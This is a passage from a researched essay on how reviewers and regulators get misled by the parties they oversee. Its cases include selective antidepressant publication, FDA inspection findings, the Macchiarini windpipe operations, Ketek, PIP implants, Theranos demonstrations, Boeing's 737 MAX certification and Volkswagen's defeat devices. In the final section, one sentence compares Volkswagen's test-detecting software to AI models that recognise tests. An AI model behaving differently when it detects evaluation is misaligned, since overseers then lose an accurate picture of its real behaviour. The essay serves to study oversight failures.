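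About 73% of the chairs said that their board relies "to a great extent" on the animal evidence in the sponsor's brochure, but only 8% said the same about experts from outside the board. Only about half thought the animal studies gave them enough information to understand the risks or the benefits.

An FDA IND also gave 91% of the chairs at least some assurance that a trial's risks and benefits were well balanced. Baugh and colleagues call this reliance inappropriate, because the FDA looks mainly at risk at this stage. Yarborough, Bredenoord and colleagues write in *The bench is closer to the bedside than we think* (2018) that the agency can let a first human trial go ahead on safety data alone, with no evidence that the drug works. Kimmelman complained that regulators leave the judgement of benefit to ethics committees. If the committees assume that the regulator has already made it, a trial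 can pass both reviews without anyone examining the evidence of benefit.

Kimmelman co-wrote the brochure study, the survey and Yarborough's essay, so a small group of researchers produced much of this criticism. Ferreira's team worked separately, but its results were preliminary.

When asked what would help with early trials in neurology, 77% of the chairs said a computer program summarising the published literature on a drug would be mostly or very helpful. Such a program would be only as reliable as the literature, which has been badly skewed for some drugs.

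### Antidepressant trials that disappeared

A company can't easily hide a failed trial from the FDA, which receives the protocol before the trial starts, but it can keep one out of the journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what the journals published.

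The FDA had files on 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results for 94% of the trials, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

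Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up under the same title, covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The articles exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when the analysis covered only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to rules requiring companies to register their trials publicly and post the results, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped.

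The gap between the published and full records could still be large for a newer drug, as it was for vilazodone. Its makers ran seven trials, but only the two that succeeded were published, so doctors did not see the five failures.

The FDA knew about all seven trials when it approved vilazodone, and the two successes met its usual standard. But the 1 in 1,600 chance of a useless drug succeeding twice applies only if the sponsor runs just two trials. If it runs seven, and a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in each, the chance of at least two successes is about 1 in 83. A reviewer therefore needs to count the failures as well as the successes. The 1 in 83 figure probably overstates the doubt about vilazodone, because three of the failed trials tested only doses below the 40 mg that worked in the successful ones.

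One published article obscured the failure of two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine. Each trial had failed by the FDA's method of analysis. The company combined them in the article and handled patients who dropped out differently, and the result was statistically significant. Turner's team pooled the two trials using the FDA's method and found no significant effect, so the published result depended on the change of method.

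Antidepressants are an extreme case, but *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010), a review of earlier work, found selective reporting in 40 medical conditions. The FDA's files are an imperfect standard for comparison because they omit trials that began after approval, and the public may see less than the reviewers did. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), researchers requested the files on six antidepressants, but the documents they received left out the average improvement in nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

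### Misconduct that inspectors found

The FDA also sends inspectors to the clinics where trials take place. They check that patients gave consent and that doctors followed the protocol, and they may compare hospital notes with the data the clinic reported to the sponsor. In the 2013 fiscal year, the agency carried out 644 of these inspections and gave about 2% of them its worst grade.

*Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) identified 57 published trials in which at least one clinic had received that inspection grade. The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of them. The 57 trials led to 78 journal articles, only 3 of which mentioned the problems. For 59 articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so ignorance of the findings is unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

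Some of the omissions were serious. In RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, inspectors gave the worst grade to 8 of the 16 clinics they visited, and the FDA judged the whole study unreliable. The article reporting its results mentions none of this. An article on a stem-cell treatment for poor circulation stated that all 26 patients noticed major improvement in the treated leg, but according to an FDA document, one of them had a foot amputated two weeks after the treatment.

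Seife could not work out how common such omissions are. The inspection documents referred to about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. Some articles may also have dropped the suspect data without saying so. Still, the FDA usually excludes data from a clinic with the worst grade when it judges a drug, while journal readers, including ethics committees considering the next trial of the same drug, often did not know that any data were suspect.

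### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA declines to approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the faults it found. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so the company's press release was often the only public account of a rejection. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

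FDA staff led by Peter Lurie compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with what the companies told the public. The letters contained 687 separate criticisms, and RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the companies' press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. The share was only slightly higher for criticisms about safety (15%) or effectiveness (16%). For 18% of the letters the company issued no press release, and for another 21% the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

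Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority*, notes that some companies' press releases left out the FDA's concern that more patients had died on the drug. A short press release wouldn't be expected to list every fault in a factory, but this concern could have been stated in one sentence.

Companies were even less open about applications that the FDA found too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 letters refusing such applications. The applicants disclosed that they had received 16 of the letters and revealed 5% of the reasons for refusal.

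According to The Rheumatologist, Lurie thought in 2015 that publishing the letters would probably require a change in FDA regulations. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 of them, mostly for products it later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters.

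While the letters were confidential, patients, investors and anyone reviewing a similar drug could not read them. The FDA was not misled, because it wrote them. Published letters make Kimmelman and London's second check easier, because a committee can now read why the FDA turned down an earlier drug of the same type. They won't help with drugs that a company abandoned before applying for approval.

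### Reanalysis of patient-level data

A regulator can avoid relying on the sponsor's summary by asking for the underlying data. The FDA generally receives electronic files of each patient's measurements. Its statisticians can repeat the sponsor's main calculation, check that it follows the plan written before the trial, and test whether the result holds under other reasonable methods of analysis. In the desvenlafaxine trials, a reviewer with these files could apply the original method of handling dropouts and see that the benefit disappeared.

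The EMA has traditionally worked from the sponsor's tables and reports, asking the sponsor for further analyses when it had doubts. In 2022 it began a pilot, planned to cover about ten applications, in which companies could volunteer to submit patient-level data. Such a pilot can show how much work reanalysis takes and whether it answers reviewers' questions sooner, but not how often it would catch a sponsor that meant to mislead, because such a sponsor is unlikely to volunteer.

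Having the data doesn't always settle whether a drug reduces deaths. In a large trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, patients on the drug appeared less likely to die than those on the older treatment. Then the FDA learned that one clinic in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that clinic's data, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant. But when analysts also excluded data from 23 other Chinese clinics they had reason to suspect, the difference became significant again.

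Unlike the sponsor's headline result, the reanalysis showed that the claim was fragile, but it didn't show whether the claim was true. The FDA still had to decide what to do. FDA investigators recommended excluding data from all 24 clinics, yet in August 2014 the drug's official label still used the full data. One FDA analyst complained that the agency had "approved drugs ignoring similar data quality issues".

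Reanalysis works best when a sponsor has real data but describes them too favourably. It can't recover a trial that the sponsor never disclosed, and it can't correct a trial in which the sponsor chose the wrong patients or too weak a rival treatment. It also doesn't help the ethics committee at the start of the process, which receives a brochure but no data files.

It is also poor at detecting invented data. Statisticians can sometimes spot made-up numbers because they vary too little or repeat too often, but a careful forger can avoid this. In a chemotherapy trial, one researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. In the data file, those results would have looked like any other patient's. Catching him required comparing the file with the hospital's own records, as inspectors later did at a clinic that had invented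 patients for a trial of the antibiotic Ketek.

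## What inquiries into medical approvals found

Comparing documents can show that a sponsor left something out, but rarely how the omission went unnoticed. Official inquiries and courts can often find out how, because they can read medical records, invoices and internal emails and question the people involved. They have produced unusually full records on a surgeon's synthetic windpipes, an antibiotic, a breast implant and a blood-testing machine.

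### Paolo Macchiarini's synthetic windpipes

In June 2011, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini replaced the lower part of a patient's windpipe with a synthetic one coated with cells from the patient's bone marrow. It was the first operation of its kind. By August 2012 he had given synthetic windpipes to two more patients there. According to RFI's *Windpipe surgeon jailed in Sweden for harming patients* (2023), he and his colleagues also operated on five people in Russia.

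No ethics committee reviewed the Stockholm operations, because nobody applied. Swedish law requires ethics approval for research on people but not for ordinary treatment, and the hospital regarded the operations as last-resort care. That left colleagues at planning meetings and, later, the reviewers and readers of medical journals to judge the method. Macchiarini and his co-authors wrote in *The Lancet* in November 2011 that the first patient had had no major complications and that, five months after surgery, he had no symptoms and an almost normal airway, with nearly healthy tissue growing over part of the implant. They also wrote that the local ethics committee had approved the procedure.

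Karolinska Institutet (KI), the medical university that employed Macchiarini jointly with the hospital, later had Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery, check these claims against the hospital's records. Gerdin (2015), in *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014*, found nothing to support the description of the patient at five months. Three days before the article went online, the man was back in hospital in poor condition and had lost 7 kg. A biopsy at eight weeks had shown scattered cells and no well-developed layer, but the article printed a picture of a clearly visible lining. The regional ethics board had no application on file.

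Gerdin also cleared Macchiarini of critics' charge that the first patient had signed his consent form after the operation. The form was dated 17 days after surgery, but the hospital's computer system showed that staff had scanned it two weeks before. However, the form covered only treatment and did not mention research.

The claim that the operations were a last resort was also doubtful. Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), which the hospital commissioned from Kjell Asplund, a former head of Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, found that none of the three patients had been in immediate danger of dying. Cancer would very likely have killed two of them eventually, and infections seriously threatened the third. Nobody had tested Macchiarini's combination of synthetic material, bone marrow cells and growth-stimulating drugs on whole animals. He also used three different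 materials in four operations, two of which were on the third patient. All three patients have died, the first with a loose implant and a chronic chest infection but no remaining cancer.

An ethics committee would probably have stopped Macchiarini. Asplund's team thought approval very unlikely, and so did Helena Hallgren Lönn, chief secretary of Stockholm's ethics board. She told Nordic Life Science that an application has to describe the animal tests, and there were none for these methods. A committee can judge an application with no relevant experiments much more easily than one that leaves out failed experiments.

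Several other checks failed before and after the first operation. When KI recruited Macchiarini in 2010, referees told it that he had been blocked from a professorship in Italy, that people doubted his research and that his CV contained falsehoods. Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, found that nobody passed these warnings on to the recruitment committee. The hospital asked for clinical references very late and hired him despite the warnings in them. It held planning meetings for only two of the three patients, and these did not cover the scientific basis or the possible risks. When his university contract came up for renewal in 2013, his department asked him to describe his own work and used the description in its proposal to keep him.

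Asplund's team thought that his account of the first patient was too positive and that this helped to keep colleagues from questioning the next two operations. The *Lancet* article itself could have influenced only the third operation, since it appeared a week after the second.

### The doctors who read the records

Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon, had doubted Macchiarini's work since 2009, when he responded in *The Lancet* to an earlier transplant that used a dead donor's windpipe. *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* recounts his objection that nobody had seen so much tissue regrow without a blood supply. But he was arguing from general knowledge and could not see what had happened to the patients.

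Four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, compared the medical records with the published articles. They say in Sjukhusläkaren, a Swedish magazine for hospital doctors, that they tried at least nine times to get the operations investigated and halted. The hospital had already stopped the transplants in 2013, after the head of thoracic surgery realized how badly all three had gone. But Macchiarini went on operating in Russia, with his university department's approval for the outside work.

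The four filed formal complaints with KI in 2014. The bioethicist Elliott (2024) writes in *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini* that KI then told them they would receive a formal warning, the last step before dismissal, and reported them to the police for breaching patient privacy. They had anonymised the patients in their report, and Corbascio had obtained permission to read the records because he expected such an accusation.

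KI did appoint an independent investigator, Gerdin, who concluded in May 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. That August the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled him, stating that the articles contained flaws but "nothing that can be considered scientific misconduct" (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). Hamsten relied on new material in Macchiarini's defence and didn't ask Gerdin to respond to it, so the sponsor's own account prevailed over the independent investigation.

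The decision lasted until Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the patients in January 2016. Hamsten resigned and Karolinska Institutet (KI) reopened the case. A national panel, the Expert Group on Scientific Misconduct (2017), found that all six articles on the windpipes misled readers about the patients' condition and gave false information about ethical approval. In *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018), KI accepted that there had been misconduct. One of the seven was a whistleblower who had co-written an article, and KI said that reporting the problem could not absolve him.

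KI had a reason for this, since co-authors vouch for what they publish. But co-authors are also most likely to know that an article is false, and a rule that punishes them for coming forward discourages them from doing so. Grinnemo and others have taken Sweden to the European Court of Human Rights. Centrum för rättvisa's *The Applicants' Reply to the Government's Observations on the Admissibility and Merits* (2024) argues on their behalf that KI retaliated against them while acting as prosecutor and judge in its own case.

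### Who was responsible

The hospital and the university each commissioned an inquiry, and the two divided the blame differently. Asplund's team, which led the hospital's inquiry, held Macchiarini ultimately responsible for the operations and the heads of two hospital departments formally responsible for patient safety. It also said that the university had driven his recruitment and that the hospital had not been independent enough of the university. The team considered the operations to be research that should have gone to an ethics committee.

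Heckscher and colleagues wrote that responsibility for the operations lay "unequivocally" with the hospital, whose staff had decided on them. But they argued that the university, KI, also had a duty to see that the rules were followed once it was clear that more operations would follow the first. KI employees had joined the discussions before and after surgery, and KI had listed the transplants among its research successes when it reported how it had used its funding. The hospital, by contrast, called the operations care when permission was at issue, and nobody made sure that anyone applied for the permits.

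The courts also disagreed. In 2022 the Solna District Court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm to one patient and gave him a suspended sentence. It acquitted him over the other two because it thought their condition justified the attempt. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) then convicted him of gross assault on all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. It ruled that the first two operations were not emergencies and that the third, though an emergency, was indefensible. The court accepted that he had hoped the method would work, but it found criminal intent because he had realised that the operations could injure the patients and was indifferent to whether they did.

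Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear Paolo Macchiarini's appeal. In January 2026, gonews.it's *Condanna definitiva per il chirurgo Paolo Macchiarini, la sconta in Spagna* reported that he was serving his sentence in Spain, leaving prison by day and returning at night. He still says that he is innocent and that the patients survived the surgery and died of other causes, according to Agenzia Impress' *Si aprono le porte del carcere per Paolo Macchiarini*.

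After the Macchiarini scandal, the hospital set up a whistleblower channel and a working group on the border between care and research, and Karolinska Institutet tightened its hiring procedures. The institute's *The Macchiarini case* shows that by 2023 a national board was deciding misconduct cases about Macchiarini's articles. That matters more than the internal reforms because it takes the decision away from an employer with a reputation to protect.

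### Ketek

The FDA's outside advisers reviewed Ketek, an antibiotic from the French company Aventis, in 2001 and wanted more evidence on its safety, particularly for the liver. Aventis then ran Study 3014, which enrolled more than 24,000 patients through about 1,800 doctors within months. In January 2003 the advisers saw the results, which were reassuring, and voted 11 to 1 to recommend approval.

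The FDA's advisers did not know that the agency's inspectors had already visited the clinic that enrolled the most patients. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, had enrolled about 400 people for a fee of $400 each, and many of them had never taken the drug or did not exist. She later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. The inspectors also found serious problems at other clinics in the study. The FDA presented the study's results to the advisers without mentioning the inspectors' findings, and later explained that it could not discuss an open investigation in public.

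The independent check gave the FDA reason to distrust the study's data, but the advisers voted without knowing its findings and gave the data full weight. If the FDA could not discuss the investigation, it could have postponed the meeting or left the study out.

Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored the trial for a contractor, had also raised concerns earlier. She told a House of Representatives hearing in 2008 that the Gadsden clinic had enrolled about 1% of the town's adults, and that she had suspected fraud on her first visit. She said the contractor had passed her concerns to Aventis, which maintained that it had not known of the fraud when it submitted the study.

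The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004. It said it had relied on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale, not on Study 3014. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug at the agency, objected in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2007) that such reports are no substitute for a controlled trial. Doctors submit them voluntarily and miss many cases, so a low count of liver injuries may only reflect underreporting.

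By mid-2006 the FDA knew that 12 patients had suffered acute liver failure after taking Ketek and that four of them had died. Ross and other staff had taken their concerns to Congress, and newspapers had reported the fraud. In February 2007 the agency withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis, which often clear up without an antibiotic, and left the drug on sale only for pneumonia. Conducting Study 3014 honestly might not have prevented the deaths, since even a trial of 24,000 people can miss a very rare injury, but it would have given the advisers accurate evidence to vote on.

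### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that some 300,000 women worldwide received. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, examined the design file and audited the factory's quality system. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone.

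The problem was that PIP's implants did not match the design TÜV Rheinland had approved. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and employees described clearing away the unapproved materials before each visit. The auditors did not test an implant or inspect the company's business records. By comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales, they might have exposed the fraud without opening an implant.

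Surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. France's medical products agency inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

By then PIP was bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. In one German case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The German courts rejected the patient's claim. French courts issued conflicting rulings, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

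Under the European court's reading, a notified body's duty to investigate further depends on evidence that a dishonest manufacturer will try to hide from it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has since changed the rule by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. A manufacturer can still cheat for years between visits, but it can no longer count on knowing when to hide evidence. It also still chooses and pays the notified body.

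### Theranos and the staged demonstration

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that its machine could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million from investors and opened testing centres in Walgreens pharmacies. Most of the tests did not need a regulator's approval before use, because the FDA had long chosen not to enforce its device rules on tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. Theranos had to persuade business partners and investors instead, and it persuaded many of them with demonstrations.

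According to a 2018 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Theranos typically took visitors to a room with one of its machines and pricked their fingers. Staff then put the sample into the machine or took it away for processing. Visitors believed that the machine had tested their blood, but Theranos often used ordinary commercial analysers because its own device could not do all of the more than 200 tests the company offered. The device only ever ran about 12 of them. At Holmes's trial, a former project manager testified about demonstration software that kept error messages off the screen. Holmes admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written, which made the reports look like independent endorsements.

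A successful demonstration is strong evidence that a product works only if a product that doesn't work would probably fail it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine works, and that a working machine would always succeed. If a useless machine would succeed only 5% of the time, one success should raise her estimate to about 90%. But if staff can secretly send the blood to a commercial analyser, a useless machine might succeed 95% of the time, and one success should raise her estimate only to 31%. The visitors mistook this second kind of demonstration for the first.

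Even without trickery, a demonstration can be almost as uninformative as a rigged one if the sponsor picks the day, the sample and the test. If the machine handles only 12 of 200 or more tests and the company picks one of the 12, visitors learn nothing about the rest. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help if the sponsor chooses every time. In a useful test, someone else chooses the samples, keeps part of each one and compares the results with an established laboratory's.

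*Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, describes how Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens, asked to see the Theranos laboratory and compare its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because its executives feared losing the deal to a competitor. Such a refusal deserves some weight as evidence, because trade secrets might justify keeping visitors away from a machine but don't justify refusing to have the same blood tested elsewhere for comparison.

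Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, had seen the machines fail quality checks and complained to managers without success. Shultz contacted New York's regulator in 2014 and became a source for Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015. In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, and its inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, the same month. They found that in one month of 2014, 29% of quality checks on the company's own devices had given results outside the acceptable range. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that some of its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

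The inspectors had examined routine records, which were much harder to stage than a visit. Theranos voided two years of results from its machines, and the agency later revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, though not patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The gap in the rules remains. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring laboratory-designed tests under its device reviews, but a federal court in Texas struck it down the next year.

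### Whistleblowers and the limits of inquiries

Insiders gave early warnings about the windpipes, Ketek and Theranos. Through their work, they saw original records that outside reviewers seldom see. But insiders were an unreliable safeguard. PIP employees helped to hide the silicone for years. The university acted on the Karolinska doctors' complaint only after a television documentary aired, and Theranos had been selling tests to patients for about two years when Cheung wrote to the regulator.

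These cases do not show that insiders usually expose bad evidence, because inquiries begin only after somebody has noticed a failure and so never examine a deception that everyone kept quiet about. Inquiries also miss safeguards that worked, since governments do not appoint investigators when an ethics committee turns down a reckless operation or a surprise audit keeps a manufacturer honest. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look decisive when it may have been one of dozens that reached the same official, most of them groundless.

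For these reasons, inquiries can explain how a check failed but not how often it fails. Four scandals among thousands of approvals could occur whether review almost always works or misses most deception. To estimate the rate, someone would have to examine a sample of approvals chosen without knowing which were bad, or deliberately send reviewers false evidence and count how often they accept it.

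## What inquiries into engineering certification found

Engineering reviewers have an advantage over ethics committees because they can test an aircraft or a car before approving it, without putting the public at risk. But these tests take time, equipment and specialists, so certifiers often accept the maker's own analysis or run a standard test that the maker has known for years. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, showed how both practices can fail.

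### Delegated certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every airliner built in the United States. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to manufacturers' employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this works. Boeing draws up certification plans, each of which covers one part of the aircraft and lists the documents that will show it meets the rules. The FAA decides which documents its own engineers will approve and which it will leave to authorized representatives, who are Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. A representative studies colleagues' evidence and, if satisfied, finds that the part complies. The FAA then reviews some of this work, chosen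 according to risk, and issues the certificate.

The FAA intended delegation for familiar, low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The main argument for using authorized representatives is that they know the aircraft better than any outsider. But Boeing pays them, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure".

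### How MCAS grew

To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the nose points steeply upward relative to the oncoming air. In one manoeuvre the FAA requires, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken instead of changing smoothly. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

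Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots reported poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on any flight. Boeing had designed an earlier version for an air force tanker more cautiously. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column.

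In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight reported a false high angle. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and 157 people died.

### A safety rating that depended on a few seconds

Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft, so Boeing could rely on one sensor only if a false activation was rated less than catastrophic. Boeing gave it a lower rating because it assumed that pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they train for, and respond within about four seconds.

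In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should design for the slower pilot. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives helped prepare them or received copies. The committee's staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

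Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would react too slowly, but one of the two did, which was a good reason to test more pilots. Even the four-second result may understate how long a pilot would take in a real emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to work out what was wrong while several of these alarms were sounding.

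The FAA was also working partly from old information. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover the expansion of MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA had originally retained the authority to approve two later safety assessments relevant to MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

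### What pilots were not told

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorized representative, who was supposed to be acting for the FAA, agreed.

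On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS stronger, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

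Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly described the system to the FAA as new, had told the agency about its wider operating range, and had let FAA staff observe it on test flights. It also said its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could handle them with familiar techniques.

The committee's report comes from its Democratic staff, but it too says that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators. It criticizes Boeing for playing the system down and giving the details in fragments to separate groups at the FAA. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, supports much of this criticism. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According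 to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the audit also says that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant", and Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant.

Yet the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash also found no breach of the rules. If these findings are right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the approval.

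### Reform and prosecution

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features. The FAA also approves each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with them.

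These changes address the ten-second result and the pressure on representatives, but the representatives still aren't independent, because Boeing employs them. Tests of pilot behavior can also be influenced. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on how the FAA reviews new technology in old designs. Boeing said it had made significant changes to its safety practices, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

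The criminal cases did little to settle who had misled the FAA. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, but his lawyers said he was a scapegoat whom Boeing's engineers had not told about the redesign. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The government had also charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed in January 2021 to defer the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department decided to drop the case in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed it that November, though he doubted that this served the public interest. Relatives of the victims appealed, and the dispute continued into 2026.

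### Volkswagen's test recognition

To test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, a regulator puts the car on rollers and has someone drive it through a published sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence every time lets regulators compare cars, but it also means makers know exactly what the test will involve. The sequence used in Europe until 2017 lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 km, with gentle acceleration.

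Volkswagen equipped diesel cars with software that detected when they were undergoing an emissions test. According to a notice of violation the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering position, for example, can reveal a test on rollers, because the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, nearly 500,000 of them in the United States.

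The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed the software, hoping to show European regulators that diesels built to stricter American limits were clean on the road. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable analysers to three cars and drive them around California, and one of them on to Seattle and back. Gregory Thompson and colleagues published the results in 2014, in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, which made it hard to attribute the Volkswagen figures to the portable equipment or ordinary driving conditions.

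Volkswagen still blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Although road tests had supplied the evidence, Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

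Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. A fixed, known test predicts ordinary behaviour only if the product behaves the same way outside the test, a concern that also applies to AI models that recognise tests. Software that detects the test is the most extreme way for a car to pass in the laboratory but pollute more on the road. A maker can also tune an engine to run cleanly only at the speeds and temperatures used in the laboratory. In 2014 the same research group measured 15 new diesel cars from several makers and found that on the road they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit.

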